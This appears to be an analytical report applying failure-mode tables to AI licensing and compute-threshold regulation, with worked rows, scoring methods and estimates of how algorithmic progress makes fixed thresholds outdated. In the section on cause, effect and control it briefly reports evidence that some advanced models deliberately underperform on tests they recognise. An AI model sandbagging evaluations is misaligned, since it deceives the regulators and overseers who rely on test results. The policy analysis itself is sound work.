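# Failure-mode tables for AI licensing and compute-threshold rules

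## Failure-mode tables and the AI rules they are applied to

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for working out how a system could fail before it does. The analyst divides the system into parts and makes a table with one row for each way a part could fail. Each row lists the failure's possible causes, its effects, and what would prevent it or reveal it in time. Engineers first used these tables on military equipment, and carmakers and hospitals later adopted them. Laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) also consist of parts with stated purposes, so an analyst can make the same kind of table for them.

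One such part is already in force in the European Union. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer carries out. Models in this class carry extra legal duties. A completed row for the rule might read:

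| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities under the extra duties | A model with such capabilities stays below 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption does not reach it | Developers find training methods that need fewer operations for the same capability | The model reaches users without the risk assessment that the extra duties require | The European Commission can classify a model by its own decision, including after an alert from its scientific panel; it can also amend the threshold | Fix a yearly date for reviewing the number, and collect test results from developers just below it |

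The number and the existing controls come from Article 51. The action is an illustration and is not part of the law.

### How to read a row

The function comes first because it determines what counts as a failure. If the analyst had written the function as "apply the presumption to every model above 10^25 FLOP", a dangerous model below that threshold would not be a failure, because the rule would have worked as written. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a military standard that later worksheets draw on, therefore requires a short statement of each item's function before the analyst considers what can go wrong.

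A failure mode is the way a part fails to perform its function, and it is easy to confuse with the cause of the failure. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a hospital step in which staff confirm a patient's known drug allergies. The failure modes are that staff do not record the allergies or record them incompletely. Inexperienced staff, time pressure and the lack of a checklist are causes. The distinction matters because one mode often has several causes, and each may need a different remedy. In the Article 51 row, a model might also escape the presumption because its developer undercounts the operations, which a yearly review of the threshold would not fix.

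To help analysts find failure modes, the Department of Defense lists some typical conditions: a part operates too early, fails to operate on time, works only intermittently, does not stop when it should, or produces degraded output or none. Most of these apply fairly easily to law. For example, a licensing decision can come too late to be useful, and a threshold can keep covering models long after they stop being unusual.

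The same standard divides effects into three levels. In the example row, the local effect is that the presumption does not apply. The effect at the next level is that the developer has no extra duties, and the end effect is that a model with serious risks reaches the public unassessed. A worksheet that listed only the local effect would make the failure look minor.

Controls are measures already in place, and actions are changes that somebody still has to make. A legal power, such as the Commission's power to amend the threshold, belongs in the control column, but with some caution, because it protects nobody until the Commission uses it. Many worksheets also score each row for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and analysts multiply these scores to rank the rows.

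### One failure at a time

The Department of Defense instructs analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system. In the example row, the analyst therefore assumes that the Commission and its scientific panel work as designed while the threshold misses the model. This keeps the table manageable, because a system with 30 possible failures needs only 30 rows. Covering every pair of failures would add 435 rows, and combinations of three or four would add far more.

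The standard does make exceptions. If nobody would notice a failure, the analyst must also consider its effect in combination with a second failure. If the item under study is a backup, the analyst must also assume the failure that made the backup necessary. The Commission's power to classify a model by decision is a backup, so a row about that power would have to assume that the threshold had already missed the model.

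Each row traces a failure from the part up to the whole. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *FMEA/FMECA*, calls the method "bottom-up" for this reason. This description fits hardware best, because the analyst can start from a list of components. For complex systems, or where no such list exists, the US standard offers a functional approach, in which the analyst starts from what the system should deliver and usually works downward. A statute has no parts list, so the analyst will normally have to use the functional approach and break the law's purpose into smaller functions. Within each row, however, the reasoning still goes upward from a single failure to its end effect.

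The UK Ministry of Defence warns that analysts who work this way may overlook important combinations of failures. In *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses*, a survey for the US Air Force, Dussault (1983) adds that single-line analysis cannot account for interactions with human operators or the environment. This gap is tolerable for a pump but more serious for a regulatory agency, which consists mostly of people and offices that respond to one another.

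### From military equipment to hospitals

The US military issued the first procedure, MIL-P-1629, on 9 November 1949, to determine how equipment failures would affect missions and people. According to Dussault, the tabular worksheets took a settled form in the 1950s, and every other technique for analysing failure effects came later. NASA used the method in the Apollo programme. Ford introduced it to the car industry in the 1970s after problems with its Pinto, according to PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* (2009). Hospitals began to use it in the early 1990s, according to Shebl, Franklin and Barber's *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012). The main accrediting body for American hospitals later required each of them to complete a proactive risk assessment of a high-risk process by 1 July 2002, and at least one a year thereafter. The rule did not prescribe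 FMEA, but hospitals turned to it to meet the requirement, according to ECRI's *Hospitals Tackle New JCAHO Requirement with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2002).

The hospital version is the closest precedent for a table about a law, since hospital procedures and the administration of a statute both consist of people carrying out steps. DeRosier and colleagues report that when staff of the US Department of Veterans Affairs tried the industrial method on care processes, they had to rewrite its generic definitions, and they built a modified method with its own worksheet. By 2009 all 153 of the department's medical centres had used it. The UK Ministry of Defence still counts it as a drawback that FMEA does not apply easily to procedures, though it accepts that a similar form can be useful for reviewing an operation. The precedent therefore supports adapting the table to laws, but definitions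 written for machines will not always fit.

### Compute thresholds, licences and reporting duties

Developers train a modern AI model using software that adjusts the model's many internal numbers as it processes large amounts of data. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms, and computing power ("compute") as three technical inputs to this work. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on the model's design and size, the amount of data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training algorithm.

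A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would need about 116 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than three years to perform 10^26.

Regulators are interested in compute for practical reasons. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track, but large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and only a few companies can make those chips. Sastry and colleagues also stress that compute is a quantity that developers can measure and report. It is also somewhat related to what a model can do, because general performance tends to improve predictably with more compute.

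A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as an initial filter that identifies models for closer examination with other tools. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts among the main advantages of the approach that models below the threshold avoid the regulatory burden. It also values the chance to examine a model before problems appear in use.

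The use of compute as a trigger is still disputed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk, because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The paper also concedes that progress in training methods will make any fixed number outdated. Both points seem right, though the first supports using compute and the second counts against it. Counting operations does not require testers to foresee a danger, but the count does not measure danger.

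Two compute thresholds have dominated the legal debate. Under the EU AI Act, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption about the model. Under the US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, crossing 10^26 FLOP obliged the developer to report to the federal government. A threshold's importance therefore depends on the legal consequences of crossing it.

A law can require a developer to obtain a licence, meaning official permission, before it trains, uses or releases an AI model. Medicines regulators work this way when they decide whether a company may sell a new drug. There is a small legal literature on licensing AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites, among other works, Daniel Carpenter's study of approval regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

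A reporting duty is a lighter rule that requires the developer to tell an authority about a training run, a test result or an incident, but does not by itself stop anything. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring developers, and the cloud companies that rent out the chips, to report training compute so that governments can see more of AI development.

When the authority does not act, a developer has to wait under a licensing rule but can carry on under a reporting rule. A shortage of staff therefore delays harmless models along with dangerous ones under licensing, while under reporting it leaves reports unread. A table that recorded only "insufficient resources" would not show these opposite failure modes.

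### The example regime

Real laws combine these instruments in different ways, which makes it hard to compare a row about one law with a row about another. The tables below therefore share a single constructed law, the example regime. No legislature has passed it. Its provisions are as follows:

- A developer must notify an agency of any training run above 10^25 FLOP.
- The developer must obtain a licence from the agency before it releases the model.
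- The developer must report incidents to the agency within 15 days.
- The agency is able to review 20 models a year.

The threshold matches the number in the EU AI Act. The other figures are assumptions that allow the rows to contain specific quantities. For example, if 30 developers apply in a year, ten applications will still be waiting at year's end.

Each part also needs a stated function. Notification is meant to tell the agency which models are coming. The licence is meant to keep models off the market until the agency has reviewed and accepted them, and incident reports are meant to reveal problems the review missed. A row records only failures to perform one of these functions.

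### Earlier proposals to apply FMEA to policy

Using such tables to evaluate policy is an old idea. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Andrews (1984) proposed a variant called IFMICE (Identification of Failure Mode, Inhibition of Cause and Effect) to evaluate policy proposals as well as engineering designs, and outlined a procedure for applying it.

Andrew McDonough, then a recent law graduate, made a related proposal for legislatures in Boston University's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Legislative Process* (2018). He treats a bill as the new product and would hold the analysis between a committee's hearings and its vote, when members have gathered evidence but can still change the text. A team of four to six people would carry it out. For a criminal justice bill, he suggests a legislative attorney, a police representative, a prosecutor, a public defender, and advocates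 or lobbyists. The team might review only the bill's wording, leaving its broader aims to the legislators, and could meet again after they revised the draft.

McDonough wants the team to include the people a law addresses, because they know the constraints under which they will have to obey it. For an AI law, that would mean including developers, who are probably best able to say how a company could stay under a compute threshold but may have the least reason to write it down. His proposal relies on the members working together towards improvements they can all accept, and he offers no completed table to show how this would work.

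In AI, FMEA has so far been used mainly by the people who build systems. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, part of the Australian national science agency's catalogue of recommended practices, presents the method as a way for development teams to identify ethical risks early. The scholarly version of the catalogue, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), cautions that FMEA cannot detect complex failures at the level of the whole system, and neither source applies the method to a regulation.

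There appears to be no published FMEA of an AI licensing or compute-threshold regime, but the literature already describes problems that one could include. Sastry and colleagues list several that could undermine compute-based rules, including progress in algorithms and hardware, narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute, and incentives to evade the rules. An FMEA would put these in different columns. Technical progress and the incentive to evade are causes, while a dangerous model below the threshold is a failure mode that either could produce. The rows for the example regime are new; they sort documented failures in this way but can't be checked against an earlier table.

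## How a regulation is broken into rows and scored

The functional approach begins with what the law has to get done, in the order in which the work happens. The law's articles are a poor guide to this, because one article may do several jobs and one job may depend on several articles. For the example regime, seven functions cover the work:

| Function | Purpose | Provision in the example regime |
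|---|---|---|
| Define who is covered | Separate the training runs that matter from the rest | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
| Learn of the training run | Tell the agency which models are coming | Notification |
| Assess the model | Find out whether the model is dangerous | Capacity for 20 reviews a year |
| Decide | Grant or refuse permission to release | Licence |
| Monitor | Reveal problems that the review missed | Incident reports within 15 days |
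| Sanction | Make disobedience cost more than obedience | None |
| Revise the rule | Keep the threshold in line with the technology | None |

No provision covers the last two functions. The regime has no penalty for a developer that stays silent and no date for reconsidering the threshold. An analyst who read the law article by article could easily miss both gaps, because no article addresses them.

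Each function depends on the ones before it. The agency cannot assess a model it has never heard of, for example, so one missed notification can lead to failures in several rows. To avoid this repetition, the analyst should enter a failure once, at the function where it begins, and list the later steps it affects in the effect column.

### Six questions for each function

The analyst next puts the same six questions to every function. Could the people responsible:

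- fail to do it at all?
- do it too late?
- do it to the wrong target?
- do it too strictly?
- do it too laxly?
- stop doing it too soon?

The questions about omission, lateness and stopping adapt the conditions that the US Department of Defense lists for hardware. The other three come from the study of regulation. *Regulatory failure* (van der Heijden, 2022), a review of the academic literature for New Zealand's regulatory agencies, separates errors of omission, in which a regulator lacks information and does nothing, from errors of commission, in which it introduces the wrong rule because its information is flawed. The review also cites a 1999 overview of the literature by Fiona Haines, who concluded that people may see failure in too much regulation, too little, or the wrong kind.

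Seven functions and six questions make 42 prompts. For the function "decide", the answers might be:

| Question | Failure mode |
|---|---|
| Not done | The agency never rules on an application |
| Too late | The agency rules after the developer has released the model in another country |
| Wrong target | The agency licenses the version it tested, and the developer releases a later one |
| Too strict | The agency refuses a safe model |
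| Too lax | The agency licenses a dangerous model |
| Stopped too soon | The agency closes the file before its testers finish |

Some prompts will produce no failure modes, and a team can mark those as not applicable. The number of rows also depends on how finely the team divides the work. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, notes that published analyses of radiosurgery list from 86 to 409 failure modes. A long table is therefore not necessarily thorough. The fixed questions mainly keep a team from listing only the failures it already had in mind.

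### Cause, effect and control

For operations, as opposed to hardware, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests columns for the operation, the deviation, its consequence and the correcting action. The six questions supply the deviations, and the analyst then fills in the rest. Four rows for the example regime could look like this:

| Function and question | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control |
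|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the run: not done | The agency does not hear of a run above 10^25 FLOP | The developer trains abroad, where the duty does not bind it | The agency cannot plan its review | The licence application, if the developer wants to release the model in the country |
| Assess: too lax | A dangerous model passes its tests | The developer repeats each test until it gets a clean result, and submits only that one | The agency licenses the model | None before release; incident reports may reveal the problem afterwards |
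| Decide: too late | An application waits into the following year | 30 applications meet a capacity of 20 reviews | Safe and dangerous models wait alike | None |
| Monitor: too lax | The agency receives an incident report and takes no action | The regime contains no power to suspend a licence | The developer keeps a harmful model in use | None |

The cause in the second row has a precedent in food safety. According to van der Heijden's review, before a 2009 salmonella outbreak in the United States that killed nine people and sickened 700, the rules let producers retest a contaminated batch until a test wrongly came out clean. Even if a test misses a dangerous model only one time in ten, a developer that runs it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one clean result, assuming the results are independent. A suitable action would be to require developers to report every result, not just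 the last.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud suggests a second cause for the same failure mode. The company's cars ran software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators did not repeat the measurements on the road. AI models may also behave differently under test without any dishonesty by the developer. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that some advanced models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. The two causes need different remedies, because a full record of test results does not help if the model behaved differently in every test from how it behaves in use.

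### Failure depends on the aim

The National Academies' *Illustrative Risk Analysis Methods* lists the definition of failure among the things an analyst must know before starting. Its sample table covers a rocket motor, for which a ruptured casing is clearly a failure, but people disagree about what counts as failure for a law. Van der Heijden points out that legislators often pursue several outcomes at once, sometimes conflicting ones, and do not always say how to measure them.

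Which of two agencies has fewer failures can depend on the aim they are scored against. Suppose that two of the 20 models reviewed in a year are dangerous. A strict agency refuses both of them, along with four safe models. A lenient agency refuses one of the dangerous models and approves the rest. If the aim is that no dangerous model reaches the public, the strict agency has no failures and the lenient one has one. If the aim is that every model gets the right decision, the strict agency has four failures and the lenient one still has one.

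The licence's stated function is only to keep unaccepted models off the market. If the team reads this literally, refusing a safe model counts as acceptable caution rather than a failure, so the table has no "too strict" row. To keep that row, the team has to add a second aim, such as letting acceptable models through within six months.

The aim against which a regulation is judged is a political choice that the analyst cannot settle. Van der Heijden describes four perspectives from which scholars judge regulation. One asks whether a rule served the public at a reasonable cost. The others look for officials who serve themselves or misjudge, for regulators who favour the industry, and for systems that change badly or not at all. A developer, a safety campaigner and a minister could each fill in the table honestly and still disagree about which rows belong in it. Each row should therefore name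 its aim, so that readers who reject the aim can discount the row.

### Where candidate rows come from

The fixed questions work well for finding failure modes but less well for finding their causes. To find causes, the analyst can draw on past failures and on other authors' lists.

Van der Heijden coded 38 articles, covering about 40 regulatory failures, for 14 possible causes. Enforcement shortfalls appeared in 18 articles, design flaws in 16, capture of the regulator by interested parties in 12, and under-resourced regulators in 11. Eighteen articles combined something the government did or neglected with something the regulated companies did. Only three named a single cause, so a row with one entry in its cause column is probably incomplete.

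Mehta's list is closer to AI. The paper proposes an early-warning system for AI that companies use internally, modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. These rules are "macro-prudential", meaning that they address risks building up across a whole sector as well as in single firms. Mehta names seven ways in which the proposed system could fail. The labels mix causes, modes and effects, so they need sorting before they can go into a table:

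| Failure named by Mehta | Best column | Likely place in the example regime |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture: the industry shapes the rules or wins over officials | Cause | Decide: too lax |
| Coordinator abuse: the state uses safety reports to spy on or punish developers | Failure mode | Monitor or sanction: wrong target |
| Compliance moats: only large companies can afford to comply | Effect | Assess or decide: too strict |
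| Global coordination gap: some countries become havens | Cause | Define who is covered: too lax |
| Innovation drag and shadow AI: rules slow useful research or push it underground | Effect | Decide: too strict |
| Procyclical incentives: developers hurry to pass a milestone before rules tighten, or hide progress | Cause | Learn of the run: not done or too late |
| Gaming the metrics: developers improve their scores without reducing the risk | Cause | Assess: too lax |

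A team working for a government would be most likely to leave out the row for coordinator abuse. The agency could perform every function on time and still misuse what it learned. To get this row, the team has to state a further aim, such as that officials use the reports only for safety. Mehta's remedies include a legal limit on what officials may use the data for and an expiry date that forces the legislature to renew the scheme.

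None of the list's seven entries is a shortage of staff, although under-resourced regulators appear in more than a quarter of van der Heijden's articles.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, offer something closer to a codebook, with rules for telling one kind of failure from another. Their main subject is a benchmark that measures how well language models predict the effects of policies. The appendix documents an earlier system that sorts failures of governance into seven "pathways", each with a missing link that would have stopped it:

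| Pathway | What happens | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding | The decisive actor works outside the jurisdiction | Coverage |
| Enforcement gap | People can see a violation, but nobody has the authority to act | Enforcement |
| Governance lag | A control exists, but the hazard changes faster | Timeliness |
| Capability leakage | A holder loses control of a capability, for example through theft | Containment |
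| Open-weight proliferation | Anyone can copy a published model, and nobody can recall the copies | Containment |
| Rivalry acceleration | Rivals cannot verify each other's restraint, so they speed up | Verification |
| Systemic dependency | Many users rely on one component and have no fallback | Resilience |

An event belongs to a pathway only if it fits that pathway better than the nearest alternative, the source text supports the match, and the match survives a sceptic's attempt to refute it. Le and colleagues apply this test to a rule that domestic cloud providers must report large training runs. If a developer rents computers abroad, the rule doesn't cover the run and the authorities don't see it. The missing link is coverage rather than enforcement, because there is no visible violation to enforce against. Higher domestic penalties would therefore do little to help, and reporting agreements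 with other countries would be a more targeted remedy.

In the example of a duty to report incidents, by contrast, the authority knows about the harm but has no power to stop it, so faster or more detailed reports would not help. Any team filling in the action column would benefit from naming plausible remedies that would not work.

The evidence for the codebook is mixed. Le and colleagues coded 57 cases by hand as chains running from a gap in governance to a missing link, then had a language model try to refute every step. At first no chain survived intact, but 27 did once the team had spelled out the evidence and the alternatives. The weakest step in both rounds was the last one, from the type of failure to the missing link. In eight of the coded cases, an official inquiry had named the link that failed, and the hand coding matched it in four. For the Fukushima nuclear accident, the inquiry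 blamed enforcement, while the case had been coded as a lack of resilience. People may thus agree fairly well on how a system failed and still disagree about what would have prevented it, which is a reason to trust the action column less than the others.

Le and colleagues also ran the codebook over 26 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and allowed the answer "other". Seven reports fitted a pathway, and the remaining 19 counted as product harms, such as biased systems, a self-driving car crash, a wrongful arrest and an error by a welfare algorithm. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the codebook does not force cases into its categories.

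That reading is fair, but the appendix seems to apply the boundary inconsistently. Elsewhere it treats two welfare scandals, over Dutch childcare benefits and Australia's Robodebt scheme, as governance failures because nobody independently checked the automated decisions. The difference may be only that official inquiries had examined those two. Under a licensing regime, a harmful product on the market can also be a sign that the assessment was too lax. The result shows that the codebook is narrow, and a team should not discard a row merely because it fits no pathway.

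### Severity, occurrence and detection

Once the rows exist, many teams score them. Severity (S) measures how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) how likely the failure is, and detection (D) how hard it is to notice in time. Each runs from 1 to 10. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study that applied FMEA to university examinations, attaches words to the ratings, including these:

| Rating | Severity | Occurrence | Chance of detection |
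|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Almost never | Almost certain |
| 2 | Very slight | Remote | Very high |
| 4 | Minor | Slight | Moderately high |
| 5 | Moderate | Low | Medium |
| 10 | Hazardous | Almost certain | Almost impossible |

The risk priority number is the product of the three:

RPN = S × O × D

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams usually deal with the highest numbers first.

The RPN can rank a failure that the team rates as minor above one it rates as hazardous, as in this example with invented scores. In the first row, a developer withholds a test result, so the agency licenses a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. The team rates this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, since an auditor would very probably find the missing result. These multiply to an RPN of 40. In the second row, a developer files an incident report a week late. The team rates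 this 4 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives an RPN of 80.

Rare and easily noticed failures do deserve less attention than common and hidden ones, so this ranking has some justification, but the scores can't be used to work out how much less. As Shebl and colleagues explain, the scales are ordinal, which means they put things in order without fixing the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

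The ranking of the rows depends on which numbers label the levels, so it is not a finding about risk. Suppose the designers of the scale had labelled the top level of severity 25 instead of 10 and changed nothing else. The order of the levels and the team's judgements would be the same, but the first row would now score 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 and rank above the second.

The product also looks more precise than it is. It can take only 120 different values, with none between 900 and 1,000, although multiplying three ten-point scales seems to produce a thousand-point scale. *Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance* calls this a fictitious increase in resolution. *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* adds that the formula weights the three factors equally and can give very different risks the same number. For example, a disaster that someone would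 catch (10, 2 and 2) and a minor problem that nobody would catch (2, 2 and 10) both score 40.

Multiplication is valid when the numbers measure actual quantities. The National Academies mention ranking by probability times expected damage. If a part has a 0.0006 chance of failing and the failure would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $6,000, and doubling either figure doubles the loss. With ordinal scores alone, one row can be ranked above another only if it is at least as high on all three scales and higher on at least one. Neither of the two rows above meets this condition relative to the other, so the scores don't determine their order.

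Mehta's paper shows that the problem can return in newer measures. Mehta proposes estimating how much damage a model could do by multiplying its effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. A very capable model in a sealed environment has almost no reach, so it scores close to zero, but its reach could grow quickly once somebody connected it to other systems. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for reach in highly capable models and has the regulator recalculate the score whenever the reach changes. Regulators could treat severity in the same way, with a rule that low scores elsewhere cannot push a catastrophic failure to the bottom of the list.

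### Action priorities

*Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* attributes the risk priority number (RPN) calculation it uses to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body. In 2019 the AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the RPN with action priorities in their joint *FMEA Handbook*.

Teams still give the three scores, but instead of multiplying them, they look up the combination in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most influence, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must either find an action or explain in writing why the existing controls are enough. The team should do the same for a medium priority and may do so for a low one.

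Scores of 10, 2 and 7 give an RPN of 140, and so do scores of 4, 5 and 7. The handbook's table rates the first set high priority and the second medium, on the grounds that a hazardous failure that is hard to notice needs action even if it is rare.

The table works less well for the earlier pair, since scores of 10, 2 and 2 and scores of 4, 5 and 4 both come out as low. The hazardous failure now ties with the minor one instead of ranking below it. Rating the hazardous failure low may be reasonable for a car part that has passed years of testing. But for a licensing agency with no track record, "remote" is a guess, and a team could sensibly rule that any severity of 9 or 10 counts as at least medium. The handbook's method transfers to law more easily than its table does, since each cell reflects how much risk the car industry was willing to accept.

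### Scores without data

A lookup table still needs scores, and a new institution has little to base them on. Nobody has yet run the example regime, so there are no failures to count the way a manufacturer counts defective parts.

The biggest gap is in data on occurrence. Van der Heijden's figures cannot fill it, because all 38 articles are about failures. They show that enforcement shortfalls feature in nearly half of the failures studied, but not how often agencies fall short. Incident databases have another bias. Le and colleagues found only foreign free-riding, enforcement gaps and open-weight proliferation in their 26 reports, but the absence of the other four pathways does not justify giving them low occurrence scores. Le and colleagues consider these pathways under-sampled, because they arise mainly in the development of advanced models or between states, while the database records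 harms from products in use.

Le and colleagues list 13 companies that registered under China's rules for generative AI or launched only after security clearance. The list is evidence that companies use such a system, but it does not show how many should have registered and did not.

The team can calculate an occurrence score without historical data when the failure follows from the law's own numbers. For example, with 30 applications a year and capacity for only 20 reviews, late decisions are certain, so the score is 10.

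Detection is difficult to score for a different reason. To know what share of failures an agency notices, you have to know how many it missed, and Van der Heijden remarks that failures that don't cause a crisis can go unseen for a long time. Mehta proposes staging incidents, such as a simulated theft from a developer, to measure how long the intrusion lasts and how quickly the responsible body reacts. An agency could get some data on detection from such exercises before it issued its first licence.

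Severity is somewhat easier to score because the team can reason from the effect, for instance by counting the months that a safe model waits. The harm from a dangerous model is much less certain. Le and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. They acknowledge that this figure applies to the field as a whole, not to any particular pathway, so the team cannot use it to score any individual row.

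Hospital studies have found that scores also vary with the people who give them. A team that does not know the answer will be tempted to write 5, and readers of the table cannot tell that guess from a measured 5. It is better to leave the cell empty and note what evidence would fill it. In the row about repeated testing, severity might be 9 and occurrence blank. Detection would also be blank until the agency had asked several developers for their complete test logs and compared them with what the developers had submitted.

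## How compute thresholds become outdated

The example regime covers training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The legislature fixed that threshold, but training methods improve and companies spend more on training every year. As a result, the rule misses capable models that better methods let developers train with less compute, and it starts to cover ordinary models as training budgets grow.

### The same capability for less compute

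Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute buys, rises by a factor g every year. If a capability needs T FLOP when the law takes effect, then after t years it needs only:

T / g^t

The table below starts from T = 10^25 and uses three rates from the research literature. The last column shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to perform the three-year figure. This calculation is based on the notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which estimate that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on such a cluster.

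| Yearly rate (g) | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | About 37 weeks |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | About five weeks |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | Under two days |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer needs only one twenty-seventh of the compute after three years. At the fastest, the run falls below the level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring. A regulator would have to divide the threshold by the annual rate, g, every year to keep covering the same capability. If the threshold stays fixed, it is ten times too high after about two years at a rate of 3, 15 months at a rate of 6, and ten months at a rate of 16.

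*The Closing Window* (2026) notes that lowering the threshold works only up to a point. As the compute needed to train dangerous models falls, developers can train them on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

This has already begun to happen with the EU's threshold. According to the draft treaty's notes, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was near the state of the art in August 2025, and its developer had trained it with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of that threshold.

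### Why the estimates differ

The rate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to 14 months). Their data cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

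The rate of 6 is the main result of a later paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Standard tests of AI models, called benchmarks, usually become too easy within a few years, so a model from 2020 and one from 2025 have rarely taken the same test. The paper gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models with no benchmarks in common and then estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls.

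The highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a 60-fold fall, so the choice of average alone changes the estimate by nearly a factor of four. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

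Some of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI measures "catch-up" progress, or how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so the larger model's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency. The catch-up rate is probably more relevant to a threshold, because learning from another model does not make a dangerous model any safer.

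The rest of the gap reflects poor data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the AI-trends research organisation Epoch AI, compares the published estimates and lists their weaknesses. The 2025 paper's estimate of 6 has a range from 2 to 50, and two other methods in the same paper gave 10 and 20. The article also notes that one of its author's own papers assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Comparing individual models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

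The article's best guess is that the necessary compute falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. After three years, that interval puts the necessary compute anywhere between 8 × 10^19 and 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, a spread of more than 15,000-fold. That range is too wide for any legislature to responsibly write a schedule of future thresholds. It is much less doubtful that a fixed threshold will become too high, since even the low end of the interval leaves it eight times too high after three years.

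The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally for large and small training runs, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that larger runs gain more. According to Epoch's account, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, and an extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. If large runs gain most, T / g^t overstates how far the requirement falls for a developer with a small cluster. But the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it is weak evidence about the training runs that regulators care about.

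The same experiments indicate that progress comes in jumps. The switch to the transformer, the modern design, accounts for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute. A law that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage every year would therefore be too strict in quiet periods and too lax after a breakthrough.

### More models above the same line

Developers have increased the training compute of leading models four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed thresholds if such growth continues.

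Kumar and Manning start with the total computing the world will devote to AI. One published analysis estimates that this grows 3.4-fold a year, while the historical record suggests 6.3-fold. They give the first figure three times the weight of the second, which yields 4.1-fold growth a year. They assume that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

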